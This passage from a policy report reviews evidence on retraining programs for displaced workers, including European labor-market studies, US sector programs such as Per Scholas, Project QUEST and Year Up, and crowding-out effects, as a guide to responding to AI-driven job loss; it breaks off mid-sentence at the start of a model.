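Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, collected 207 evaluations of active labor market programs, about half of them from the German-speaking and Nordic countries. For each combination of program type and participant type in an evaluation, they recorded up to three estimates, covering the first year after the program ended, the second year and later years. They coded each of the resulting 857 estimates as positive, negative or indistinguishable from chance. Where a study measured participants' employment rate, they also recorded the size of the effect in percentage points.

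In the first year after a program, participants' employment rate was on average 1.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the program. The gain was 5.4 points in the second year and 8.7 points after that. A few very large estimates pull up these averages, and the medians are 1.0, 3.0 and 4.9 points. The pattern differs by type of program.

| Type of program | First year | Second year | Later | Estimates behind the last figure |
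|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 | 35 |
| Job-search help and monitoring | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 7 |
| Subsidies to private employers | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 | 16 |
| Temporary public jobs | −3.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 | 6 |

Effects could appear to rise over time simply because evaluators tend to follow better programs for longer. Card and colleagues therefore compared estimates for the same program at different dates. The effect of training still rose between the first and second years, then leveled off. The effect of hiring subsidies did not rise, so the 21-point figure probably reflects which programs had long follow-ups. Job-search help had a small, steady effect, as one would expect from a service that speeds up the search without teaching a trade.

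These figures are measured from the end of the program, so they leave out most of the lock-in. The "first year" for a five-month course begins five months after enrollment, and for a two-year course it begins after two years with little or no pay. Few of the evaluations recorded costs, so the averages can't show whether the later gains made up for that time.

The averages also provide little information about pay, which accounts for most of what long-tenured American workers lose. The participants who gained most had already been unemployed for a long time. Their employment rate was 13 points higher in the second year, compared with 4.3 points for people on ordinary unemployment benefits, who are more like the recently laid off. Card and colleagues report smaller effects for "older" participants too, but they put everyone aged 25 or over in that group, so the result is weak evidence about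 55-year-olds.

### German retraining for a new occupation

West Germany spent about €3.6 billion a year on training unemployed people between 1991 and 1997. Courses lasted from a few days to three years. The most demanding kind was full-time, typically took two years and qualified the trainee for a different occupation. About a fifth of the 350,000 people who entered training in 1993 took this kind of course.

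In *Long-Run Effects of Public Sector Sponsored Training in West Germany*, Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch (2005) matched people who began training in 1993 or 1994 with similar unemployed people and followed both groups for up to eight years. Every type of course reduced employment at first. Some shorter courses then raised it, but their effects faded. Two-year retraining raised employment by more than 10 percentage points, and the gain lasted until the records ended.

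Even if a two-year course permanently raises employment, it can take many years to make up for the work trainees miss while in class. Suppose half of the trainees would otherwise have been working. For every 100 trainees, that is 100 years of lost work. If 10 more of the 100 have jobs afterwards, it takes ten years to make up for the lost time, which is longer than Lechner and colleagues could observe. The gains offset the loss sooner if the new occupation also pays better, or if few of the trainees would have found work anyway.

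A long course also depends on a forecast of which jobs will exist when it ends. Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch, in *The Curse and Blessing of Training the Unemployed in a Changing Economy*, found that training in East Germany after unification generally raised employment and earnings in the long run, but that the longer courses did not help the men who took them. They attribute this partly to caseworkers who badly misjudged which skills employers would want.

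In 2003 Germany stopped sending unemployed people to particular courses and began giving some of them vouchers. Caseworkers still decided what recipients would study and for how long, but recipients chose the school and had three months to enroll. Officials told caseworkers to award vouchers only to people with at least a 70 percent chance of finding a job after training. *Employment and Earnings Effects of Awarding Training Vouchers in Germany* (Doerr, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2014) compared everyone who received a voucher in 2003 or 2004, including those who never used it, with a sample of other unemployed people. Recipients did worse than similar people for a long time. After four years they were slightly more likely to have a job, but they earned no more.

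The results were better for people without a vocational qualification and for courses that led to one. Those courses typically took two to three years, while shorter courses averaged five months. The advantage of the longer courses fits the earlier West German result, but Card and colleagues found no general advantage for programs longer than nine months. The qualification may therefore matter more than the length of the course.

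### Danish caseworkers and birthdays

The Danish study by Humlum and colleagues uses a quasi-experiment based on birthdays, a stronger method than the matching used in the German studies. Unemployed Danes who draw benefits must meet a caseworker, who may assign them to a classroom course, a work placement or neither. People who refuse an assignment lose their benefits. Many job centers assign clients to caseworkers by the day of the month they were born. For example, one caseworker takes people born from the 1st to the 7th, and another takes those born from the 8th to the 15th. Some caseworkers assign courses more readily than others, so a client's birthday affects the chance of training but should not otherwise affect the search for work.

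Within a job center, having the caseworker who assigned the most courses rather than the one who assigned the fewest raised a client's chance of classroom training by about 8 percentage points. Dividing the gap in later work between the two caseworkers' clients by this difference, as Hyman did with lenient and strict investigators, gives about 29 extra hours of work a month two years after job loss for each additional person assigned to a course. Employment was 21 percentage points higher, although the average trainee's courses totaled only 52 days.

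The evidence that training helped is good, but the true gain could be a good deal smaller than this estimate. The estimate is three times the average second-year effect of training in the European and other studies that Card and colleagues collected. It applies only to people whose assignment depended on the caseworker, few of whom would have found work without a course. Dividing by 0.08 also magnifies any flaw in the comparison more than twelvefold. For example, if caseworkers who assigned more courses also gave better advice, the estimate would include the effect of that advice. Humlum and colleagues checked for this and found that those caseworkers were no more experienced and did not meet clients sooner. Among people who left unemployment without ever meeting a caseworker, outcomes did not depend on day of birth.

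When Humlum and colleagues instead compared trainees with similar people in the same records who had not trained, training appeared to reduce work. They conclude that people who end up in courses have worse prospects than their records suggest, perhaps because people with a job offer pending avoid training. This gives more reason to suspect that the American voucher studies missed a gain for displaced workers. Card and colleagues found that randomized and non-randomized studies gave similar results on average, which suggests that the bias is not always so large. But only about 13 percent of their training estimates came from randomized trials, so this is weak evidence about training studies.

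Most of the long-run gain came from people who finished their courses. Some others found work before their course began, possibly to avoid it. Vocational courses, a category that in this study includes support services such as counseling, moved people into new occupations, while job-search courses helped some people return to their old occupation faster. Both kinds of course increased time worked by 20 to 30 hours a month. Earnings rose by 28 percent, about as much as hours, so training helped people find jobs without raising their hourly pay. A laid-off worker who would soon find a job anyway, at lower pay, might therefore gain much less.

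Humlum and colleagues also report that training helped people more if they came from occupations that firms could easily move abroad, many of them office clerks. These people worked 55 more hours a month after assignment to a course, compared with 19 more for everyone else. This is the study's closest evidence on AI-driven job loss, but it is weak because a gap at least this large would arise by chance 14 percent of the time if training helped both groups equally.

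### Danish workers who changed occupation after an injury

A second Danish study, *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023), examined a more radical change of career. It followed people who had accidents at work between 1995 and 2017 that permanently reduced their ability to do physical jobs. Their earnings fell by 40 percent and did not recover. Some had a vocational qualification that gives direct entry to a related bachelor's program. A carpenter, for example, can enroll in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener must finish high school first. People with and without direct entry had similar earnings before their accidents, so a later earnings gap between them measures the effect of access to a degree.

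Injured workers who took a degree because they had access to retraining earned 25 percent more than before their injury. Without that access, they would have ended up entirely on disability benefits. The government recovered its spending on tuition and income support four times over, through taxes and lower benefit payments. Humlum and Plato, in *Reskilling and Resilience*, estimate that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers.

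Only about 13 percent of injured workers enrolled in any degree within ten years of the accident. *Rebuilding careers* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that about 30 percent of injured workers in their twenties and thirties went back to school, compared with 7 percent of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50. Humlum and colleagues estimate that a degree would repay its public cost for about a third of workers between 40 and 50. They find little reason to expand retraining for the oldest workers.

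The returns were high largely because the alternative was a lifetime on disability benefits. A laid-off bookkeeper would probably find some job even without retraining, so the government would save less by paying for her degree. The degrees also moved people from physical work into desk work, and most built on what the workers already knew. Anders Humlum told the association, "We don't see any craft workers or coal miners taking up programming courses." Workers with cognitive injuries did not go back to school, so the study provides no evidence of a comparable route for people whose thinking skills have lost value.

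### Sweden's mass training and its job security councils

In *Assisting Workers Displaced by Structural Change*, Leigh (1995) thought the United States could learn from Sweden, Germany and Japan, which he described as having stable, nationwide systems of employment services and training. By then the Swedish system was under severe strain. Unemployment had risen from under 2 percent in 1990 to about 8 percent in 1993, and the government expanded its programs in response until they enrolled about 5 percent of the labor force.

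Some years later, Lars Calmfors, Anders Forslund and Maria Hemström reviewed the evidence and concluded that Sweden's training programs of the 1990s had not improved participants' chances of finding a job, although studies of smaller programs in the early 1980s had found gains. Jobs were scarce, and participants could renew their right to unemployment benefits by joining a program, so some probably enrolled for the income. The three economists recommended smaller programs and an end to using training to renew benefits. Gerard van den Berg and Johan Vikström, however, found that Swedish training raised earnings in the long run. The 1990s showed that a country can't count on repeating past results when it enrolls many more people in a slump.

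In Sweden, employers and unions set up job security councils through collective agreements, starting with white-collar workers in the private sector in 1974. Employers fund the councils with a small percentage of payroll. A worker can see an adviser as soon as the employer gives notice, which by law comes one to six months before the job ends, depending on length of service. The adviser helps with job applications and career choices, and the council can pay for a short course. Since 2022 the government has also supported mid-career workers who study for up to 44 weeks, even if they haven't lost their jobs, by paying up to 80 percent of their salary below a cap.

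Most of the councils' clients find new work within a year, but this doesn't prove that the councils work, because many are experienced professionals who would have found jobs anyway. The better argument for the councils is that they can start helping before the worker has lost any pay, while Trade Adjustment Assistance often came months after the layoff.

### What would work the same way in the United States

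The delay before training pays off should also occur outside Europe, since it comes from time spent in class and not from European institutions. By the 30th month, a person who took a five-month course has been out of class for about two years, and the effect of training has usually leveled off. Mathematica Policy Research was therefore probably right that a longer follow-up would not have shown the short courses in its American voucher trial to be effective. A two-year course would have ended only six months before the 30th month, so the trial could not have been a fair test of one.

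Income support is harder to transfer. Denmark pays unemployment benefits for up to two years, at 90 percent of previous pay up to about $3,075 a month. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would hit that limit and receive about $74,000 over two years. American unemployment insurance normally lasts 26 weeks, and at 47 percent of pay it would give the same person about $14,000. Long benefits let people finish a long course without running out of money, though they shift some of the cost of lock-in to taxpayers rather than reduce it. West Germany went further in the 1990s by counting time in training as work when calculating a person's right to future benefits.

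Danish caseworkers can send people to courses they would not have chosen, whereas an American voucher program reaches only people who apply. This difference matters because Humlum and colleagues estimate that the people most reluctant to train gained the most, though their estimate is imprecise. They also note that average gains for trainees might be lower in countries with less generous benefits.

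American recipients also have more say over what they study. In an experiment described by Doerr and colleagues, seven American sites randomly assigned voucher recipients to different amounts of freedom and guidance. Six to eight years later, all the groups were equally likely to have jobs, but the group that caseworkers had guided most closely earned the most. Closer guidance would be easy to copy, although caseworkers in East Germany badly misjudged the market.

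National qualifications may be the hardest part to reproduce. A German who retrains as an office clerk completes the full curriculum of an apprenticeship, and employers across the country know what the certificate means. Danish carpenters can enter a particular degree program because the education system counts their trade as preparation for it. American vouchers usually pay for short courses, and a certificate's value depends on whether local employers trust the school.

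## Training built around one industry's employers

Sector programs try to earn employers' trust by involving them before anyone enrolls. Work Shift reports that the best of these programs have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, compared with about $800 for the average training program. The case for retraining as an answer to AI therefore depends heavily on whether the best programs can be expanded. Three organizations have produced large gains that lasted at least seven years, but many attempts by others have produced small gains or none.

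### How a sector program works

Program staff first look for an industry with unfilled local jobs that pay well, don't require a four-year degree and can lead to promotion. Most have picked information technology (IT), health care or manufacturing. They then ask employers which skills new hires lack and build a course around the answers, preferably one that ends in a certificate that firms across the industry accept.

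Per Scholas, a New York nonprofit, has trained people for IT jobs this way since 1998. In the early 2000s it taught computer repair and refurbishment. A decade later it was preparing people for two industry certificates, A+ and Network+, which lead to jobs as help-desk and field technicians. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that its ability to change what it teaches may be one reason Per Scholas did well in two trials about eight years apart.

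Programs then screen applicants, who may have to pass a drug test, show reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, or have a high school diploma, depending on the program. They also have to attend interviews and information sessions, which tends to weed out people who are not committed. Those admitted to the programs in the WorkAdvance trial, described below, got 5 to 12 sessions on job readiness and between 2 and 32 weeks of technical training. Staff helped them with problems that might make them drop out, found job openings and recommended them to employers. After graduates started work, staff kept in touch with them and their employers to sort out difficulties and help the graduates move up.

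### Results of the randomized trials

The first major trial was the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, which the nonprofit research group Public/Private Ventures published in 2010 as *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets*. Starting in 2003, it randomized 1,014 people at three established programs, one of which was Per Scholas. Of the other two, Jewish Vocational Service in Boston trained medical office staff in about 20 weeks, and the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, ran courses of two to eight weeks at employers' request. In the second year, people offered a place earned 29 percent more on average than the control group, with gains of 27 to 35 percent at each program. At Per Scholas, the offered group earned $19,343 that year and the control group $14,680, according to the *Per Scholas evidence summary*. The gain there over the full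 two years was not statistically significant, because trainees had earned less while in class.

WorkAdvance tested whether other organizations could get similar results. The research organization MDRC helped four providers adopt the same model, and between June 2011 and June 2013 a lottery decided which of 2,564 people could enroll. All were unemployed or earning less than $15 an hour, with family incomes below twice the federal poverty line. The table combines early results from Katz and colleagues with those in Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022), *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*. All figures are effects of being offered a place in the program.

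| Provider | Target industry | Increase in share working in that industry after about two years | Gain in yearly earnings, years 2 and 3 | Gain in earnings, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | 42 points | $4,877 | $4,844 |
| Madison Strategies Group, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | 23 points | $870 | Not statistically significant |
| Towards Employment, northeast Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 18 points | $1,532 | Not statistically significant |
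| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Environmental cleanup | 11 points | −$90 | $2,534, not statistically significant |

Only the Per Scholas earnings gains are clearly larger than chance would produce. The average gain across the four sites in the second and third years was $1,965, or 13 percent, but about two-thirds of that came from Per Scholas, which had roughly a quarter of the participants. The other three sites averaged a gain of about $870 a year, which is no more than ordinary training produces.

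Per Scholas also had the most experience, having run most parts of the model since 1998, though not the support for graduates after they started work. Two of the others were essentially building new sector programs, and some providers needed more than a year to get every component running. Kanengiser and Schaberg view the later results more favorably than average earnings alone would suggest, because Per Scholas, St. Nicks Alliance and Towards Employment all raised the share of people earning at least $40,000 in the seventh year. This evidence is weak, since at Per Scholas and St. Nicks a difference that large would arise by chance 7 to 9 percent of the time if the program had no effect.

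Per Scholas's earnings gain has held up in dollars but shrunk as a percentage. It was 31 percent in the second and third years, when the control group earned less than $16,000 a year, and 14 percent in the seventh, when the control group earned $35,651. This partial fade-out happened because the control group's pay rose, not because trainees' pay fell.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, takes much longer, 23 months on average, and costs about $14,400 per participant. It pays tuition and other costs for low-income adults who study full-time at community colleges, mostly for nursing and other health jobs, and requires weekly counseling. In a randomized trial of 410 people, those offered a place earned modestly less than the control group for two years, and their earnings gain was not statistically significant until the fourth year. The gain reached 21 percent in the sixth year and was still 15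 percent in the eleventh. The evidence summary *Project QUEST*, which covers 14 years, reports a gain of about $6,000 a year over the last six. The results for years 13 and 14 were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a trial this small.

Mark Elliott, who ran the evaluation, told the San Antonio Report that these were the longest-lasting earnings gains ever found in an American workforce program. He added that "only five or six organizations in the country" had shown significant gains in a study this rigorous, which is a very small base for a national response to job loss.

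Year Up has the strongest results. It takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. They spend six months learning technical and office skills and six months as interns, often at large companies, while receiving a small stipend. A trial randomly assigned 2,544 people either to be offered a place or to a control group. Near the end of the sixth year, those offered a place were earning $1,895 more a quarter, a gain of 28 percent, according to the federal Administration for Children and Families' *Benefits that Last* (2022). Gains of around $2,000 a quarter continued to the end of the seventh year. Over the seven years, society gained $2.46 for each dollar spent.

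### The dispute over Project QUEST and Year Up

In November 2021 the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that rates education research, reviewed both programs and reached much less favorable conclusions. It found that Project QUEST increased college credits and industry certificates, but it found no effect on earnings and a negative effect on college degrees. It found that Year Up raised earnings only in the short term.

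The economist Harry Holzer objected in the Brookings essay on sector programs that the clearinghouse looked at Project QUEST's results only in the third, fifth and seventh years. It also dismissed any result with more than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, where he would accept 10 percent. Two of the four studies behind its QUEST rating were about other Texas programs modeled on QUEST, and it left out longer follow-ups that came out earlier in 2021.

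The last objection matters most, and it settles the dispute over Year Up, because a gain of about 30 percent in the seventh year of a large trial is not a short-term effect. The clearinghouse's caution about Project QUEST is better justified. Ignoring the fourth and sixth years was arbitrary, but at a 10 percent significance standard, a study that tests a useless program on twenty outcomes would be expected to find about two "effects" by chance. Holzer also accepted that the clearinghouse had corrected some statistical problems in the original studies. QUEST probably raises earnings, but a study of 410 people in one city can't establish by how much, or whether the program would work elsewhere.

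### Why the earnings gains arise

Most of what displaced long-tenured American workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, so it matters whether sector programs raise pay or mainly help people find work. In Katz and colleagues' data from WorkAdvance, people offered a place worked in 0.25 more calendar quarters than the control group over the second and third years, an increase of 5 percent, but earned 13 percent more. At the control group's average pay, the extra work accounts for about $1,500 of the $3,900 that the offer added to earnings over those two years. Most of the rest must have come from better pay or longer hours among people who would have worked anyway.

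Participants earned more mainly because they moved into occupations where average pay was 19 percent higher than in the control group's occupations. Year Up had a similar effect, raising the share of people with a job paying at least $15 an hour from 15 to 46 percent after 18 months. Its effect on employment disappeared in the third year, but its effect on earnings persisted.

Pay in the target jobs also helps explain why the WorkAdvance sites differed. According to census data from 2013 to 2015, computer support specialists earned an average of $48,959 a year and network administrators $62,944. Pest control, one of the most common jobs among St. Nicks trainees, paid $27,193. Personal care aide, the most common job at Towards Employment, paid $13,026, partly because many aides work part-time. Coaching and employer contact cannot produce a large raise if the target job pays that little.

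Katz and colleagues consider three explanations for why a course would open up such jobs. One is that firms provide too little training in widely useful skills because a competitor can hire the worker away after they pay for it. A nonprofit doesn't have that problem. Another is that the programs respond quickly to shortages, and their graduates earn a premium until others learn the same skill. If so, the premium should fade, but the gains have lasted between five and eleven years in the trials with long follow-up. That favors the first explanation, though the gains might still fade later.

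The third explanation is that support and job placement produce most of the gains and the course adds little. WorkAdvance provides a rough test, because two of its sites at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. The sites found that this worked poorly and largely abandoned it in the fall of 2012. People who enrolled later seem to have gained more, but the difference could be due to chance, and nobody randomly assigned participants to placement or training. This is only suggestive evidence that the course matters.

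Three later trials of health care programs, including one in San Diego and one in Seattle, found no detectable earnings gain after three years. Katz and colleagues point out that people offered those programs got little more training than the control group did, and that the target jobs seem to have paid less than the ones Project QUEST aimed for. By contrast, a program for manufacturing jobs in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. The label "sector program" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular program will work, and the pay of the target job and the amount of additional training are better ones.

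### What screening does to a trial

According to The Stochastic Parrot, the programs that work turn away four in five applicants. People often discount the results for this reason, since applicants who get through tests and interviews might have done well without the course.

A randomized trial separates the effect of training from the ability and motivation of the people who pass screening. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 200 pass its screening. The program then offers places to 100 of them, chosen by lottery, and turns away the other 100. If the first group later earns $5,000 a year more, ability and motivation can't explain the difference, because both groups passed the same tests and interviews. All the trials in Katz and colleagues' review held their lottery after screening, so they made the same kind of comparison.

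But the trial did not measure what the course would have done for the 800 people who failed the screening. If it would have done nothing for them, offering it to all 1,000 applicants would have raised average earnings by $1,000, about the same as ordinary training. So screening alone could account for the whole gap between the best sector programs and the average program. It is extreme to assume that none of the 800 would have benefited, and some surely would have. But a government that multiplied the $5,000 gain by the number of jobseekers in the country would overestimate the benefit, perhaps by a lot.

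Screening may also help these programs work. An employer who has hired five good technicians from Per Scholas has a reason to interview the sixth. Applicants who lost the lottery were just as able, but no one with a track record was recommending them. If a program grew by admitting weaker applicants, some would do badly at work, and employers would trust its recommendation less, which would hurt everyone it trained.

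### Attempts to copy successful programs

The Center for Employment Training in San Jose is the best-known example of a success that others could not repeat. It trained people in a workplace-like setting and involved local employers, and two studies in the late 1980s found large gains in young people's employment and earnings. In the mid-1990s the Department of Labor funded a test of the model at 12 sites. MDRC's *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* reports that only four sites reproduced it faithfully, all of them older programs that the center itself ran. Even at those four, young people offered a place had no higher employment or earnings over four and a half years. Women's early gains disappeared after 30 months.

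The center's methods may have been as good as before. MDRC notes that the new sites served young people who were perhaps more employable, in a stronger job market, with more training available elsewhere. The control group may therefore have done better without the program. An AI retraining program would face the same problem in a city that already has other good courses, although a weak job market might widen the gap between participants and the control group.

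Evidence on programs modeled on Project QUEST is also limited. The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement, in the Rio Grande Valley, increased college credits and certificates but had not raised earnings significantly after three years. Holzer expected earnings gains to follow, because such credentials usually raise earnings. That is possible, since Project QUEST's participants had no statistically significant earnings gain at that point either.

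Year Up is the best evidence that a sector program can grow. Its trial covered eight cities, and the gains were large in nearly all of them. But one organization ran every site, so the trial shows that Year Up could open new offices, not that a state agency could reproduce the program from a manual. The program also depends on employers, who pay $16,700 of the $28,290 cost per participant for their interns, according to a 2026 summary of the trial by Arnold Ventures' evidence-based policy team. Enrolling ten times as many people would require ten times as many internships, which would be hard to find in a slump.

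A new program would also need time, since building relationships with employers and learning to track local demand for skills can take years, according to Work Shift's summary of Roodman and Massenkoff's review. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) argues that Year Up and similar programs could grow a great deal, but that serving thousands more workers would take changes such as shorter routes to a job. A shorter version might work, but it would differ from the program that succeeded in the trial.

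Federal training records provide some support for working with employers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* finds that partnerships with private employers and apprenticeships had the highest rates of success. However, the records can't separate the effect of the programs from the kind of people who got into them, since employers usually choose the people they agree to train.

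Anthropic says the central recommendation of Roodman and Massenkoff's review is to invest now in testing and expanding the most promising programs, including rapidly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results carefully. This seems right, because nobody has yet tested whether Per Scholas or Year Up could grow quickly without losing quality. It would be better to run that test before a wave of layoffs, since even a good program would need a year or more to hire staff and several more years to show whether earnings had risen.

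### Who among workers displaced by AI could benefit

Most participants in these trials had low incomes, and few had long careers. The average Per Scholas applicant in WorkAdvance was 31, and only 13 percent had a job when they applied. Sector programs would therefore have to change whom they admit in order to help most displaced workers. Year Up excludes anyone over 24, and the WorkAdvance income limit would have kept out many laid-off office workers whose spouses still had jobs.

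A 38-year-old records clerk who earned $42,000 and can now find only a $30,000 job in a store would probably pass the reading and math tests. Fifteen weeks of full-time training, the length of the Per Scholas course, would cost her about $8,700 in lost pay. If her earnings then rose by $4,844 a year, the gain for Per Scholas participants in the seventh year, she would make up the lost pay in less than two years and recover about 40 percent of her $12,000 pay cut. She might gain more, since Per Scholas participants who worked at all that year earned an average of about $46,000. She might also gain less, because part of the benefit for low-income participants plausibly comes from having someone persuade employers to consider them, and a clerk with fifteen years of good references needs that less.

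Project QUEST would suit her less well. Two years of full-time study would cost her up to $60,000 in lost pay, and at a gain of $6,000 a year she would need up to ten years to earn it back. QUEST's participants gave up less because their pay was low.

A lawyer who earned $150,000 would gain nothing from any of these courses. Even network administrators earned only $62,944 on average, well under half her old pay, and she could probably earn that much with her existing skills. Roodman and Massenkoff warn, according to Work Shift, that sector programs are not meant for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to get back to their previous incomes. The same is true to a lesser degree of the insurance adjuster who earned $70,000. In general, a sector program helps people whose best available job pays less than the entry-level job it trains them for.

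That entry-level job also has to exist. Help-desk work involves answering routine technical questions, often in writing, and chatbots can do this well enough to reduce the number of people needed. Work Shift reported in 2026 that hiring was still tightening for early-career workers, and young people's employment has fallen furthest behind in occupations with high AI exposure. Those figures cover many occupations, so they don't show how much demand for IT support has fallen. But they are a good reason not to assume that a Per Scholas graduate in 2027 will do as well as one did in 2012.

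Field technicians, who install and repair equipment on site, may be safer for now. The data centers that companies are building will also need people to run them, but not many. OpenAI expects its planned complex in Ohio, which could cost up to $500 billion, to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term ones. Health care and skilled manufacturing probably offer more openings, and Per Scholas has changed what it teaches before. A program that kept sending people to help desks because that worked in the last trial would repeat the mistake of the Houston college that offered air-conditioning repair to laid-off oil company professionals.

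## What happens when many people are trained at once

Per Scholas is small enough that its graduates hardly affect New York's job market. If a government put 100,000 people through the same course, they would compete for help-desk jobs with one another and with other jobseekers, and some would get jobs that someone else would otherwise have got. This crowding out can make a mass program much less useful than a trial of the same course suggests.

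### Why an ordinary trial misses crowding out

Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and 100 vacancies, and employers will not create any more. Without a program, half of the jobseekers find work. Now suppose a lottery assigns 100 of them to a training course, and 60 of the trained and 40 of the untrained find jobs. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but 100 people have jobs, the same number as without the program. The trained did 10 points better than they would have without the program, and the untrained did 10 points worse.

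The lottery makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop the course from harming the control group. In a large city, most of the harm would fall on people outside the trial, so the evaluator would never see it. The example is extreme, because employers usually create some extra jobs when good applicants become easier to find. To measure crowding out, evaluators need comparable places where nobody got the program.

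### The French experiment

In 2007 the French labor ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries to measure the effects on both those who were offered help and those who weren't. One lottery determined whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local areas would get an offer. The other chose who got the offers within each area. The economists could then compare jobseekers without offers in program areas to those in areas where nobody got one.

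The experiment tested help with finding a job, not training. A caseworker met each client at least once a week and looked for suitable openings, and clients attended workshops on skills such as résumé writing. The agency received a quarter of its fee when a client enrolled and the rest only if the client signed a job contract for at least six months and was still employed six months later.

The table shows the effects after eight months on the share of people with a long-term job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. It covers the 11,806 people surveyed who were not working when the lottery took place. "Weak" labor markets are areas with above-average unemployment, and the figures for them include only people who became eligible between April and July 2008 and so were searching during the recession.

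| Comparison | All areas | Weak labor markets | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an offer, against people without one in the same areas | +2.5 points | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| People without an offer, against people in areas with no program | −2.1 | −7.7 | −0.9 |
| People with an offer, against people in areas with no program | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row, and the program would have looked like a modest success. The last row shows that people with an offer did about as well as they would have if the program had never existed. Only 35 percent of them enrolled, and the rest faced the same extra competition as people without an offer.

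For every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found a long-term job within eight months because of the program. But for every 1,000 enrolled, about 2,300 others in the same areas did not get the help, and crowding out kept about 48 of them from finding one. Crépon and colleagues warn against reading much into the net loss of 12 jobs, since the true figure could easily be zero. The gains to participants were also brief, as people without an offer had caught up by twelve months.

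The evidence of harm is strong in weak labor markets but much less so elsewhere. The 2.1-point loss across all areas is only marginally significant, and it fell mostly on men, for reasons the economists could not explain. The loss should also have grown with the share of people who got offers, but it did not clearly do so. The experiment may have been unable to detect such growth because eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of young jobseekers. Raising the share with offers from 25 to 75 percent therefore affected fewer than 10 in every 100 young people looking for work. Some of the harm may also have fallen on less educated jobseekers, whom the survey did not cover.

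Other studies of job-search programs have had mixed results. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of Britain's New Deal for Young Unemployed that found no significant harm to ineligible people in the areas the program served, and a Danish trial that found hints of substantial harm.

### Crowding out from training

Job-search help helps some people reach existing vacancies sooner, so it should cause more crowding out than a course that teaches a scarce skill. *Treatment evaluation in the case of interactions within markets* (Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg, 2010) is the closest test of training. It studied courses for unemployed people in France from 2002 to 2006, treating each combination of occupation and region as a separate labor market. It matched trainees with similar people who did not train, then followed each market over time as the share of trainees changed.

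Ferracci and colleagues found that the effect of training on employment fell as the share of trainees rose. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because officials may train more people when they expect fewer jobs. The study reduced that problem by using the hiring forecasts that French caseworkers consulted. The result also has a less worrying explanation than the French placement experiment does. When many people train for the same vacancies, they compete mainly with each other, and the untrained may face less competition for other jobs. In either case, a government can't predict the total gain from a large program by multiplying the gain per person in a small one by the number of people it plans to train.

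The main argument on the other side comes from Sweden. Its Knowledge Lift program, which ran from 1997 to 2002, aimed to bring adults with little schooling up to upper secondary level. More than 10 percent of the labor force took part in the first few years, and the same share of the United States labor force would be about 17 million people. In *The aggregate labor market effects of the Swedish knowledge lift program*, Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman (2008) estimated that the gains to participants would be 1.5 to 2 times as large as the gains from training a single person.

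They attribute this to employers choosing which jobs to offer partly based on who is available. Advertising jobs that require a full secondary education is risky for a firm if few applicants have one. Once many more do, firms advertise more of these jobs, which also benefits people who already had the qualification. People who remain low-skilled lose because firms create fewer jobs for them.

This is a forecast from a model fitted to 1996 data, and it assumes that the courses raised people to the higher skill level. It also describes the long run, after employers have had time to respond, while the French experiment lasted less than two years. The two results are compatible, since crowding out may be large at first and shrink later, provided that employers still want the skill. The expansion of adult education also drew many teachers away from regular secondary schools.

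### What a million offers would buy

Even without any crowding out, training at the average program's cost and effect would do little to reduce mass unemployment. One million offers at $13,000 each would cost $13 billion. If each offer raised the chance of having a job by two to three percentage points, 20,000 to 30,000 more people would be in work, at $430,000 to $650,000 per additional worker. Training is better value than this, because the jobs may last for years, some of the benefit goes to people who would have worked anyway, and the government recovers more than half of its spending. But one percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. At the midpoint of the estimated effect, putting that many into work would take 68 million offers and cost nearly $900 billion.

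WIOA's adult and dislocated worker funds paid for training for about 147,000 people in the year to June 2025, counting some people twice. If a million people were offered training and six in ten accepted, as adults did in the JTPA trial, 600,000 would train, four times as many. Finding the money would be easier than finding the teachers. The federal government spends over $230 billion a year on more than 150 education and workforce programs, according to Fortune (2026), so $13 billion would add about 6 percent.

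Private funding is much smaller. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, began in June 2026 with more than $500 million, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Its partners include Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. At $13,000 each, $500 million would pay for about 38,000 offers and get roughly 800 to 1,200 more people into work. The same article cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. If that figure, the top of the firm's range, proved correct, RAISE US would have about $20 for each lost job.

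RAISE US plans to pilot programs and incentives, so it makes more sense to judge it by what it learns. If it found a program that raised employment by ten percentage points, a million offers would put 100,000 more people in work. But the gain per offer would probably shrink as the program grew, because attempts to copy the best sector programs have often failed.

### When job losses outpace training places

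Trainees can also crowd each other out of the courses. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which instructors, training places and counselors are limited. The number of displaced workers who move into new work each year is:

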